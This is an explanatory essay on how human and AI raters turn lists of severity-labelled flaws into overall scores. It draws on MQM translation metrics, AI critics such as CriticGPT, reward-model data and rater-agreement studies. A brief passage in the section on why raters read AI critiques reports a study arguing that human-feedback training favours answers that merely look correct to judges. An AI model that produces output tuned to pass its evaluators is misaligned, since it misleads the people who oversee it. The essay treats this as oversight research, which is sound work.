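# How raters weigh minor and critical flaws when forming an overall judgment

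## From a list of labelled flaws to one judgment

Reviewers of translations, computer programs, scientific papers and AI-written answers often list the flaws they find, with one comment for each. Many review systems give each comment a severity label, such as minor, major or critical, to show how much the flaw matters. The least severe comment is a nit, short for nitpick, which points out a trivial flaw that the author may ignore. The whole list is called a critique. A rater, who can be a person or an AI model, then turns the critique into a single overall judgment, which may be a score out of 100 or a choice between two competing answers. The labels alone do not determine this judgment, because each label describes one flaw and the judgment has to cover all of them.

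In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), an AI system read German translations of English text, highlighted what it took to be errors and marked each one minor or major. Professional translators then deleted false alarms, changed labels they disagreed with, and gave the translation a score from 0 to 100. No formula connected the marks to the score, so a translator who had confirmed one major error and three minor ones had to judge how much they should lower it.

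Software teams face a similar decision, usually a yes or no, when they review a proposed change to a program. In Anthropic's *Code Review* service, AI agents comment on the change and label each finding Important, Nit or Pre-existing (a bug that was there before the change). The service neither approves nor blocks the change, leaving that decision to the team's usual process.

### Why raters read AI critiques

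Raters miss flaws, especially in long or expert work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique short summaries. Labelers who were shown these critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review programs into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about fifty minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than AI critics did, including one called CriticGPT. The team also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic raised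 a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate run without critiques, a second contractor did so in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had raised a problem, so part of the gap may come from how the answers were selected.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe AI-written code arriving faster than people can examine it thoroughly, and an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change inside OpenAI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours answers that look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to resemble those people miss.

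A rater with help does not necessarily judge better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the facts in AI-written sentences. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI checker 87.7%. Raters who saw the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence relied on them too much, and in the cases where the AI was least sure, showing only search results and evidence worked better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. Committees of three unaided people got 62.5% of the questions right and the AI 65.3%, but they failed on different questions. On the questions the AI got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw the AI's candidate answers. Those committees saw suggested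 answers rather than lists of flaws, so the figure does not transfer directly to critiques. McAleese's team did test critiques on a hard choice, between a passing and a failing solution to a competition problem, and found that they made no significant difference.

### What becomes of the judgment

Overall judgments are often used as training data. Developers of AI models collect large numbers of them to train a reward model, which learns to score answers and whose scores are then used to train another model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model typically takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The most common kind is trained on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other, and it learns to give the preferred answer a higher number.

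Raters usually express the preference on a graded scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers often discard the grades and keep only the winner. A security hole and a badly named variable are then recorded the same way if each decided a comparison. The winner may also be a poor answer, because raters choose only among the answers shown, and all of those may be wrong.

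### Four answers to one request

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a short Python function for a website where people store documents. The function takes a list of file names, reads those files from the user's folder and returns their combined text. The programmer specifies that it must return empty text for an empty list and never open a file outside the user's folder. The model produces four answers, and a reviewer writes a critique of each.

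| Answer | Flaws in the critique |
|---|---|
| A | Eight minor: a variable named `tmp2`; an import the program never uses; a misspelled word in a comment; no description at the top of the function; a mixture of single and double quotation marks; one overlong line; a comment that merely repeats the code; a loop where a built-in command would be shorter |
| B | One major: given an empty list, the function returns the text of every file in the user's folder |
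| C | One critical: the function does not check the file names, so a name that begins with `../` can reach into another user's folder and return that person's files |
| D | One critical, the same as C's, and six minor, the same as the first six of A's |

We assume here that the labels are correct and the lists are complete. The critical flaw is realistic. McAleese and colleagues print a real request for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked only whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. The critic's comments on the answer resembled the list for D, with the security hole at the top and complaints about a file mode and an error message below.

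Answer A does what the programmer asked, but its untidy code has eight minor flaws. Answer B is tidy but has one major flaw, which makes it go wrong in a situation that may come up every day or never. Counting the flaws makes A look worse, but B's flaw is labelled as more severe. To compare the two answers, a rater needs a severity ratio, the number of minor flaws that lower the judgment as much as one major flaw, and the critiques don't provide one.

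C raises a different problem, which is whether anything could make it acceptable. The code is short and clear, and it handles the empty list, but a missing check exposes other people's files. The rater's rule for combining labels determines whether such virtues can ever offset that flaw. This is easy to confuse with the effect of circumstances. If the programmer meant to run the function only on a private laptop with no other users, the missing check would matter much less, but then the reviewer should change the flaw's label and could keep the same rule.

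D has all of C's flaws and six more, with no extra merits, so it seems odd to rate D higher than C. A rater might still see no reason to rate D lower, because nobody should use either answer and the six extra flaws are therefore irrelevant. How raters should judge an answer that has a security hole among many spelling mistakes is a separate question from how they do judge it.

The result also depends on the form of the judgment. A rater who gives scores can put both C and D near zero. If the rater must instead choose between them and ties aren't allowed, the training data will include a preferred answer that exposes users' files.

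### Two kinds of rule

Under a compensatory rule, enough minor flaws can outweigh a major one. The idea comes from research on how people choose between options. *Clarifying values*, a review of methods that help patients weigh medical decisions, defines such a rule as one that lets a high score on one attribute offset a poor score on another. For example, a patient might accept a harsher treatment for a better chance of recovery. A list of flaws contains no high scores, so the offset depends on the number of flaws, and an answer with no major flaw can rank below an answer that has one if it has enough minor flaws. The rater has to weigh every kind of flaw on a common scale and take the whole list into account. Schemes that deduct penalty points for each error set these weights in writing. A rater who goes by overall impression may also be applying weights, without knowing what they are.

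A veto rule lets one flaw above a set severity decide the outcome, whatever else is present. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives an example in which a buyer's criteria have sorted three cars into the class "good". The buyer then notices that one of them takes 29.6 seconds to accelerate, which is too slow, and adds a veto at 29.5 seconds. The car drops out, although it met the other requirements. People often discover their vetoes this way, after an option they cannot accept has passed. A rater with a veto does not have to decide how much the forbidden flaw should count against the others, but does have to decide whether the veto starts at critical flaws, say, or already at major ones. A veto does not rank the options that fall on the same side of its threshold. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of decision strategies, describes a related method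 that does. The chooser ranks the attributes by importance, takes the option that is best on the first, and looks at the second only to break a tie.

### Rating the work and rating the critique

A rater who has an answer and a critique of it can judge either one, and the two judgments can easily differ. Saunders and colleagues use "critiqueability" for whether the answer contains flaws and "helpfulness" for whether a given critique of it is valid and useful. In one of their examples, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The critique points out the omission, and it is a good critique because the summary really does have that flaw.

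Minor flaws cause the most confusion here. In A, the variable named `tmp2` counts slightly against the code, but a comment complaining about it may count against the critique. McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare critiques and record whether each one missed a clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it reported a problem that did not exist. They told contractors to favour critiques that avoid nitpicks. They had in mind a hard case in which one critique describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, and another raises two minor quibbles and makes no mistakes. Which critique is better is a fair question about reviewers, but the answer does not measure how bad the program is.

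Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment, in which a comment is worth making when the expected saving from a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. By that measure, a correct comment can have negative value. Their example is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. Comments in scientific reviews also vary in importance. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, item by item. One of them wrote that an AI's comment had raised a major issue that all the human reviewers missed.

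Ratings of critiques and ratings of answers are also used to improve different systems. McAleese and colleagues used their contractors' ratings of critiques to train the critic. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every finding its reviewer posts and uses the counts to tune the reviewer; pressing either button doesn't change the proposed code. Ratings of answers train the model that writes the answers, so a rater who scores C higher because the comment on it was clear rewards the model that left the flaw for the critic's work.

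## What the severity labels mean and how far raters agree on them

The comparison of answers A to D assumed that every label was correct. Whether a label is correct depends on how the scale defines its levels, and scales define them differently.

### Levels set by consequence, levels set by kind

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scheme, ESA, in which raters mark the minor and major errors in a translation and then give it their own score from 0 to 100. Under the ESA guidelines, an error is minor if the style, grammar or choice of words could be better or more natural. It is major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or makes it less usable. These definitions overlap because the definition of minor lists kinds of flaw, while the definition of major lists effects. A grammar mistake that turns "she owes" into "she is owed"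 fits both, and the guidelines give no rule for choosing.

The older Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme that turns labelled errors into penalty points. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error's severity as its effect on the usability of the text, ranging from neutral to critical. *What is MQM*, a help page from the software company Smartling, recommends the neutral level for personal preferences, feedback and even praise that reviewers want to record without lowering the score. Neutral is therefore a closer match for a nit than minor is.

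A reviewer who labels errors by their effect has to know what the work is for. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, points out that an error may be critical in one translation project and minor or neutral in another. Transius, at the University of Geneva, gives the example of a punctuation mistake, which can be critical in a sensitive passage and make no real difference elsewhere. Labels based on the kind of error are easier to apply, since the reviewer only has to recognise a spelling mistake, for example. But errors of the same kind can have different effects, since a misspelled file name can stop a program from running while a misspelled word in a comment does nothing to it.

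*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) uses both principles in a single nine-level scale to score factual errors in the answers of 21 language models.

| Score | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | An accurate and complete answer |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A slip that would not mislead a careful reader |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong detail, such as a middle name, in an essentially right answer |
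| 1.5 | Moderate imprecision | A claim that might lead someone to a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2 | Moderate error | A wrong claim that readers would rely on, such as a person's country of origin |
| 2.5 | Substantial error | Several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question |
| 3 | Major error | An answer built around a wrong central claim, such as the wrong law |
| 3.5 | Minor fabrication | A confident invention confined to one part of the answer |
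| 4 | Major fabrication | Invention of much of the answer, such as a court case that never took place |

Scores up to 3 reflect how badly the answer would mislead a reader, but the top two levels depend on how the error came about. A wrong middle name scores 1, but if the model made the name up and stated it confidently, the error also fits the definition of 3.5, even though the reader is equally misinformed. The higher score is defensible because an invented detail is a reason to distrust the rest of the answer, but it no longer measures the harm this one error does.

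Three experts also sorted a sample of the errors by cause. They found no fabrications among the mildest errors, compared with 39% in the 2-to-4 band. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind rather than degree. Part of that result follows from the scale, which reserves its top two scores for fabrication.

### Raters first have to agree that there is a flaw

Kocmi and colleagues also had ten professionals who had used MQM before apply it to English-to-German translations, then repeat the work two months later. Raters marked an error that overlapped one from the first round in only 29.3% of cases, and the severity also matched in 16.9% of cases. The team then compared these raters with a separate group that had annotated the same translations for a research competition. Errors overlapped between the groups in 50.2% of cases, and the severity also matched in 23.7%.

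It would be a mistake to read the 16.9% as a measure of how well raters agree on severity. A rater who doesn't mark a flaw the second time never reaches the question of how severe it is. Subtraction separates the two kinds of mismatch:

| | Same rater, two months apart | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No overlapping error | 70.7% | 49.8% |
| Overlapping error, different severity | 12.4% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping error, same severity | 16.9% | 23.7% |

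The competition's group marked far more errors than the other group, 3.37 per passage against 0.53. The more errors one group marks, the more likely it is that some mark will overlap one from the other group. This is why raters seem to agree more with the other group than with themselves.

Where two marks overlapped, their severity labels matched in 58% of cases when the same rater made both marks and 47% when the marks came from different groups. Both groups labelled 67% of their errors minor and 33% major. Random labels in those proportions would match 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because raters find major errors more reliably than minor ones, so the errors marked twice probably include a higher share of major ones. Still, the figures provide little evidence that two labels on the same error agree more often than they would by chance.

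Raters also disagree over whether a flaw exists in tasks other than translation. For *ArabiGEE* (2026), two annotators explained the grammatical errors in 1,000 pairs of Arabic words, labelling the type of error but not its severity, and disagreed on 213 pairs. They differed more often over whether a given dimension of error, such as spelling, was present than over its type when both had found it. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators, medical experts and fact-checkers judged whether passages of medical text contained an error. Within each group, raw agreement was moderate to high, but it was low after a correction for chance, which discounts the matches expected when raters give most passages the same verdict.

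Raters can agree much more on severity when they don't have to find the flaws themselves. For *SITAR* (2026), two annotators sorted the same 120 gaps, taken from a speech recognition test, into three tiers and agreed on 108 (90%). Given how common each tier was, they would have agreed on less than 40% by chance. The task differs from MQM in too many ways for the comparison to show how much searching lowers agreement. But a rater who receives a finished critique has an easier task than the reviewer who has to write one, because the flaws have already been found.

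### How many levels raters can tell apart

Raters need training even when they only have to separate critical flaws from the rest. *How2Everything* (2026) tested AI-written instructions for practical tasks, and annotators listed every "critical failure" they saw. In the first 300 annotations, many people either flagged any difference from the reference instructions as critical or overlooked indisputable failures in text that read smoothly. Agreement was 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers added examples of differences that were not critical, but agreement on where the first failure occurred was still only 0.307. They therefore used only a yes-or-no label for whether the instructions contained any critical failure. On that label, individual annotators agreed with the rest about 85% to 88% of the time.

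Wang's nine levels require much finer distinctions. In a pilot, one person scored 100 answers and reliably told apart six of the nine levels, using 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 less often. Three experts later scored 519 answers. Averaging their scores removed some of the noise, raising reliability from 0.66 for a single expert to 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

The half-steps affect Wang's main result, a ranking of models by how quickly their errors become less frequent as severity rises. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the correlation between the new ranking and the original was only 0.43, and with five levels it was 0.16. Wang concludes that users of the scale must keep all nine levels. The ranking therefore depends on distinctions that the person in the pilot did not reliably make.

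### Where people and models differ

Most of the scores in *ERRORQUAKE* came from language models acting as judges. One expert checked 340 answers that a judge had scored 2, meaning a moderate error. The expert agreed with 47.9% of the verdicts, found 18.5% debatable and thought 33.5% of the answers deserved 0.5 at most. When people gave a 2, they overrated the error in 13.7% of cases. The models had marked down correct answers for hedging, for rounding a number differently from the reference, and for writing "king" where the reference had "emperor". In the pilot, the judges flagged every answer that the human rated 2.5 or above. This is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the published rates imply that there were only two such answers and that the judges flagged eleven.

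Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested whether people and models rank kinds of error in the same order. They took eight pictures of people and wrote four false descriptions of each in Chinese. Each false description differed from a correct one by a single character, which made the person's age, gender, type of clothing or colour of clothing wrong. Twenty-five university students, who had not been told to expect errors, rated every false description from 0 to 100 twice, once next to the picture and once next to a correct description, so each student gave 64 ratings. The table gives the estimates for descriptions shown with the picture.

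| Error in the description | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average score) | 52.8 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Clothing type, relative to age | +0.6 (n.s.) | +12.9 | −4.6 (n.s.) |
| Clothing colour, relative to age | −20.1 | +2.1 (n.s.) | −10.4 |
| Gender, relative to age | −27.6 | −9.2 | −13.8 |

People took a wrong colour almost as seriously as a wrong gender, whereas GPT-4o scored it like a wrong age. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, came closer to the human order of severity but with smaller gaps. Replacing the picture with a correct description hardly changed people's scores for age errors (a drop of 1.9 points, not statistically significant), but it raised GPT-4o's by 32.3 points and Doubao's by 27.1. With the description, people were also nearly 8 points milder about errors in colour and clothing type, relative to age errors.

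Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up social norms about gender but lack the human brain's special handling of colour, though their experiment didn't test this. Newer models have also replaced the ones they used, so those gaps may be gone. The human order varies too. In an earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, people rated colour errors as the worst, ahead of gender errors, and Sun and colleagues had expected to reproduce that result.

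### Severe flaws and severe raters

In research on exams, "severity" means a rater's general harshness, the opposite of leniency, rather than a flaw's effect on the work. A severe rater tends to give low scores whatever the work contains.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The models' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human average to 189 below. Yet all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant shift in scores doesn't affect correlation. On English essays that two trained people had each scored, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale and the models' by 15% to 33%. Because a range across eleven models will naturally exceed the gap between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and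 the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

Leniency is the easier problem to fix, because one can estimate how much a rater usually over-scores and subtract it. With 100 human-scored essays for calibration, Sunkavalli reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove. Leniency also cancels out when the same rater scores both answers in a comparison, but a wrong label on one answer's flaw doesn't, because it affects only that answer.

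*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that experts and models both find major translation errors and then underrate their severity. Three professional linguists annotated each of 600 English-to-Russian translations on a five-level scale, where 4 and 5 correspond to major errors. Two of the linguists served as the reference for testing the third, who marked 65.3% of the errors that the reference rated 4 or 5. The third linguist rated only 54.0% of them 3 or higher, so about one in six of the major errors that the linguist found got a 1 or a 2. The equivalent shares were 74.7% and 61.3% for GPT-5.4, and 72.2% and 56.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

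But the standard for comparison is another expert's opinion, and the test starts from errors that this expert rated high. Some of those ratings will be high by chance, so a second expert's ratings will tend to be lower even if neither expert is harsher overall. Sunkavalli had the same problem. The models seemed too generous to weak essays and too hard on strong ones, but when one person's scores were used to sort the essays and another's to check the models, the pattern held in only two of four sets.

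The totals that Popov and colleagues report also count against general underrating. The third linguist gave 1.01 major labels per translation, only slightly fewer than the roughly 1.1 that each reference linguist gave. GPT-5.4 gave 1.55, more than any of the linguists, and still "underrated" major errors by this test. So the result is better evidence that raters disagree about which errors are major than that they all mark too low.

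### What one wrong label costs

A common MQM weighting deducts 1 point for a minor flaw and 5 for a major one, so moving a flaw from minor to major adds 4 points to the deduction. If answer A has eight minor flaws and answer B has one major flaw, A loses 8 points and B loses 5. If a second reviewer rates one of A's flaws as major, A loses 12.

Random mislabelling makes a long list of minor flaws look worse, on average, and a single serious flaw look better. If each label had a one-in-six chance of being wrong, roughly the rate at which the third linguist marked down major errors, all eight of A's labels would be right only 23% of the time. A's flaws can only be mislabelled as more severe, so its average penalty would rise from 8 points to 13.3, while B's would fall from 5 to 4.3 because its one flaw can only be mislabelled as less severe.

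Missed flaws can affect the score even more than changes in severity. Of every 100 errors marked in the first round of Kocmi's MQM test, 71 had no counterpart two months later and 12 had a different severity. If two-thirds of the unmatched errors were minor, like the errors overall, they carry about 164 penalty points, while the changes in severity account for about 50. Between the two groups, the same calculation gives 116 points for unmatched errors and 106 for changed severity, so there the severity labels matter almost as much as which errors raters find.

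Under a veto rule, a wrong severity label can affect the overall judgment more than any number of points. If only critical flaws disqualify an answer, a reviewer who labels C's missing check "major" instead of "critical" lets the answer pass.

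## Adding up penalty points

MQM's penalty points are an example of a weighted sum, the simplest compensatory rule. The reviewer counts the flaws at each level of severity, multiplies each count by a fixed penalty and adds up the results:

Total penalty = (minor flaws × minor weight) + (major flaws × major weight) + (critical flaws × critical weight)

With the earlier weights of 1 and 5, answer A gets 8 points and B gets 5. If a critical flaw adds 25 points, C gets 25 and D, which also has six minor flaws, gets 31. A lower total is better, so the ranking from best to worst is B, A, C, D. A's eight minor flaws therefore count for more than the flaw in B, whose function returns every file when it should return none.

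If a major flaw carries 10 penalty points instead of 5, B's total rises to 10 and A, which still has 8, becomes the better answer. The order of A and B depends only on the severity ratio, which here is the major weight divided by the minor weight. B ranks higher when the ratio is below 8, and A when it is above 8. Adding up points therefore can't determine how many minor flaws are as bad as one major flaw, because whoever set the weights has already decided that number.

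### Demerits on the factory floor

Factory inspectors added up penalties decades before translators did. In *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928), Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, described a way to rate telephone equipment. The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, used his method to track the quality of the equipment it received and the workmanship of the people who made it. According to *Statistical methods in quality control X. Classification of defects and quality rating* (1946), the percentage of defective units is usually enough to rate a simple product with few things to check, but a complex product can be defective in many ways, so inspectors have to sort its defects by seriousness before they can rate it.

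Dodge and Mary Torrey later published a plan that assigns 100 demerits to a very serious defect, 50 to a serious one, 10 to a moderately serious one and 1 to a trivial one. Bell set its quality standards in units such as demerits per item, and inspectors checked samples of a product against them. The inspectors were judging a production line, so it mattered little if the weights gave one telephone a misleading score. Such an error matters more when someone uses a weighted sum to choose between two individual pieces of work.

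### Why a major error costs 5 points

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM to compare translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English ones, some of them by people and the rest by machines. They worked through short passages called segments, with three translators annotating each one. The team then applied these penalties:

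| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Minor, all other kinds | 1 |
| Major | 5 |
| A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors | 25 |

Translators could mark at most five errors in a segment and had to choose the most severe, which limited the effect of long segments. A segment's penalty therefore ranged from 0 to 25. Minor punctuation errors received a very small penalty because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. Freitag and colleagues included these errors mainly to separate systems that were otherwise equal. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", still received the full 5 points.

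To choose the weight for major errors, the team fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10 (the MQM standard recommended 10 at the time). For each value, they resampled the data to check how stable the ranking of the systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They did not test which weight came closest to a translator's own overall score, which would have been difficult because one group of translators marked errors and a separate group gave scores from 0 to 6.

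The published results suggest that rankings of systems are weak evidence about the right severity ratio. In the Chinese-to-English test, each system lost between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment to minor errors and between 2.71 and 5.08 to major ones. If a major error had carried a penalty of only 1 point, the systems would still have differed by up to about 0.47 points on major errors, but by only 0.08 on minor ones. The best two and the worst two would have kept their places, while some of the closely matched systems in between would have switched. The comparison between A and B depends much more on the weight, because one has only minor flaws and the other only a major one.

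Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, also chose weights by stability. They used Google's translations of 5,538 Chinese social media posts, in which two professional translators had marked errors that changed the emotion. The team drew two samples of 5,000 posts, ranked the scores in each and measured how similar the two rankings were. They repeated this a thousand times.

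| Minor / major / critical | Average correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.271 |
| 1 / 3 / 9 | 0.053 |
| 1 / 5 / 15 | 0.049 |
| 1 / 5 / 25 | 0.052 |

Qian and colleagues kept penalties of 1, 5 and 10, which they describe as MQM's suggestion. These penalties also produced scores from −100 to 0, a range that suited the instructions they were writing for AI models. The gap in the table is hard to interpret because a post gets the same score in either sample, and they don't explain how they paired the posts in one sample with those in the other. Even the highest correlation is low, and it doesn't measure whether a rater would agree with the totals.

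*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes one institution that did use its raters' verdicts to set error weights and a pass threshold. In its old records, evaluators had marked errors but judged whether a translation was acceptable by overall impression, so one with two or three errors could fail and one with twenty could pass. The institution calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, then tried several sets of weights and kept the one that came closest to matching the verdicts. Because the verdicts corresponded so loosely to error counts, any single threshold was bound to contradict some of them.

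### The same four critiques under other weights

The default MQM weights that Lommel and colleagues give are 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and critical errors. They recommend exponential steps because the risk grows from one level to the next. Freitag's team also set a top penalty of 25, but reserved it for garbled segments and had no critical level. They dropped that level because its definition often depends on context, and they expected raters to disagree about where major ends and critical begins. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of how AI translates memes, merges the major and critical levels because it found no meaningful difference between them in fluent translations. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) instead sets a higher penalty of 100 points for a critical error, which it defines as one that makes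 the translation unusable and may cause harm.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI system with a much flatter scale. It rates each error from 1, for a slight change of wording, to 4, for a substantial distortion, and adds the ratings. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as minor and 3 and 4 as major, so a major error adds at most as many points as four of the mildest errors.

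The table applies several of these schemes to the four answers. For Freitag's scheme, it treats each answer as one segment and C's flaw as major. For FACET's scheme, it rates every minor flaw 1, the major flaw 3 and the critical flaw 4.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default: 1, 5, 25 | 8 | 5 | 25 | 31 |
| The same with major at 10 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| Qian and colleagues: 1, 5, 10 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
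| Freitag and colleagues: 1, 5, at most five errors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| *FACET*: 1 to 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

On FACET's scale, answer A, which is untidy but correct, scores worse than answer C, which exposes other people's files. If a critical flaw counts for 10 points instead, A scores better than C, but only by 2 points, and three more nits in A would put it behind C again.

A rater may mark at most five errors in a segment, and five minor errors carry the same total penalty as one major error. Within a segment, minor errors therefore can't outweigh a major one, even though the scheme simply adds up the points. The limit applies to each segment separately, so in a longer text, minor errors spread over several segments can still outweigh a major one. The limit also gives A, B and C the same total, although the three answers are very different.

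Many schemes multiply the severity points by a second weight for the type of error. A law firm might give accuracy a higher weight than style, while an advertiser might do the reverse. The ratio between major and minor flaws then depends on their types. If security has a weight of 5 and naming a weight of 1, a minor security flaw adds as many points as a major naming flaw. If a reviewer treats all eight of A's flaws as matters of taste, they fall at the neutral level and get 0 points each, so no number of them can equal one major flaw.

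### Long work and short work

A long text contains more errors than a short one of the same quality, so its total penalty is higher. The annual translation competition WMT, whose annotators use a version of Freitag's weights, does not correct for this. It adds the points in each segment, whereas the current standard model divides them by the number of words (*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, 2026). Adding points this way does little harm when every system translates the same segments, but it makes totals for texts of different lengths hard to compare.

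The usual correction is to subtract the penalty per 100 words from 100. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a machine translation scores 72.1 on a sample scorecard, which means 27.9 penalty points per 100 words. The unit can vary, and the meme study divides by the number of subtitles or memes instead.

Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, use such a formula for translations between English and Arabic dialects:

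Score = 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words), or 0 if the result is negative

The weights are 1, 5 and 25. If each of the four answers were 100 words long, A would score 92, B 95, C 75 and D 69. If they were 20 words long, A would score 60 and B 75, while C and D would score 0.

Without the lower limit of 0, those two short answers would score −25 and −55. The limit keeps one terrible sentence from dominating an average, but it also hides differences among sentences that would otherwise score below 0. Fanar-9B, one of the models that Magdy and colleagues tested, scored 78.32 when translating into Emirati Arabic and 6.46 when translating into Moroccan Arabic. With an average that low, many of the Moroccan sentences had probably reached 0, so further errors in them would not have lowered the score.

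Dividing by length also reduces the penalty for a serious flaw in longer work. If C's function were part of a 1,000-word program with no other flaws, the program would score 97.5, higher than A, which is 100 words long. But the missing check exposes the same files no matter how much good code surrounds it. Dividing makes more sense for flaws such as spelling mistakes, whose effect on a reader depends on how often they occur.

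A per-word score is also hard to read because acceptable work clusters near 100. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a legal client who tolerates 5 points per 1,000 words, a score of 99.5, while a help forum might accept 28 points, a score of 97.2. They propose stretching the scale. If a client allows 20 points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85, those 20 points must lower the score by 15. Each point therefore lowers it by 0.75, and a text with 15.6 points scores 88.3. Stretching the scale makes the pass mark clearer but doesn't change the severity ratio.

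### Counting one mistake twice

A weighted sum depends on how the reviewer divides the problems into separate flaws. If the variable `tmp2` appears on ten lines, one reviewer may record one nit and another ten. A reviewer could also count C's missing check as two critical flaws, one for file names that begin with `../` and one for names that give a full path to another folder. C's total would then double to 50, although a single correction might fix both.

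When one mistake causes several errors, adding up penalty points for each can overstate the harm. At Bell, if somebody wired a terminal strip one position off, all ten of its connections were wrong, but the consequences were much less serious than those of ten unrelated faults, so inspectors counted fewer than ten defects. Lommel and colleagues, who developed MQM, also note that statistical methods treat errors as independent, although in real texts some errors occur only because of others.

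A written formula can't account for flaws that share a cause, so someone has to group them before adding up the points. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), the researchers left this to the AI models that judged the translations. They told the models to start from 100, deduct more for major errors than for minor ones and avoid double-counting, but didn't specify how many points to deduct. They also calculated separate totals with fixed weights of 0, 1 and 5, and they warn readers not to treat the models' own scores as such totals.

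### A limit that grows more slowly than the text

Dividing by length assumes that a text ten times as long may contain ten times as many errors. But *Beyond linearity* (Pantcheva, 2023) reports research at the translation company RWS in which reviewers became more sensitive to errors as the sample grew. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations with the same experience. Its evaluators might fail a one-page sample for one major error, but they would fail a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven.

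The same paper introduced a scoring model in which the limit on errors grows more slowly than the text, and three of its authors later developed it further. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, surveyed quality managers at three large institutions about how many minor errors they would accept in samples of up to 20 pages, with 250 words to a page. The questions came in random order, and the instructions told the managers to answer from experience without calculating. One institution gave these answers:

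| Pages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable minor errors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The model describes this pattern with a logarithm:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + b × x)

E(x) is the number of penalty points allowed in a text of x words. The value a sets how generous the limit is overall, and b sets how soon the curve flattens. An institution finds both values by choosing limits for two text lengths. If it allows 2 points in 250 words and 5 in 1,000, then a is about 3.688 and b about 0.00288. The limit for 3,000 words is then 8.4 points, compared with 15 under the proportional rule, so a text with 7 points passes and one with 9 fails. Gladkoff and colleagues also describe a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors. It passed under proportional scoring, but expert reviewers rejected it, and the logarithmic model set the limit at 16.

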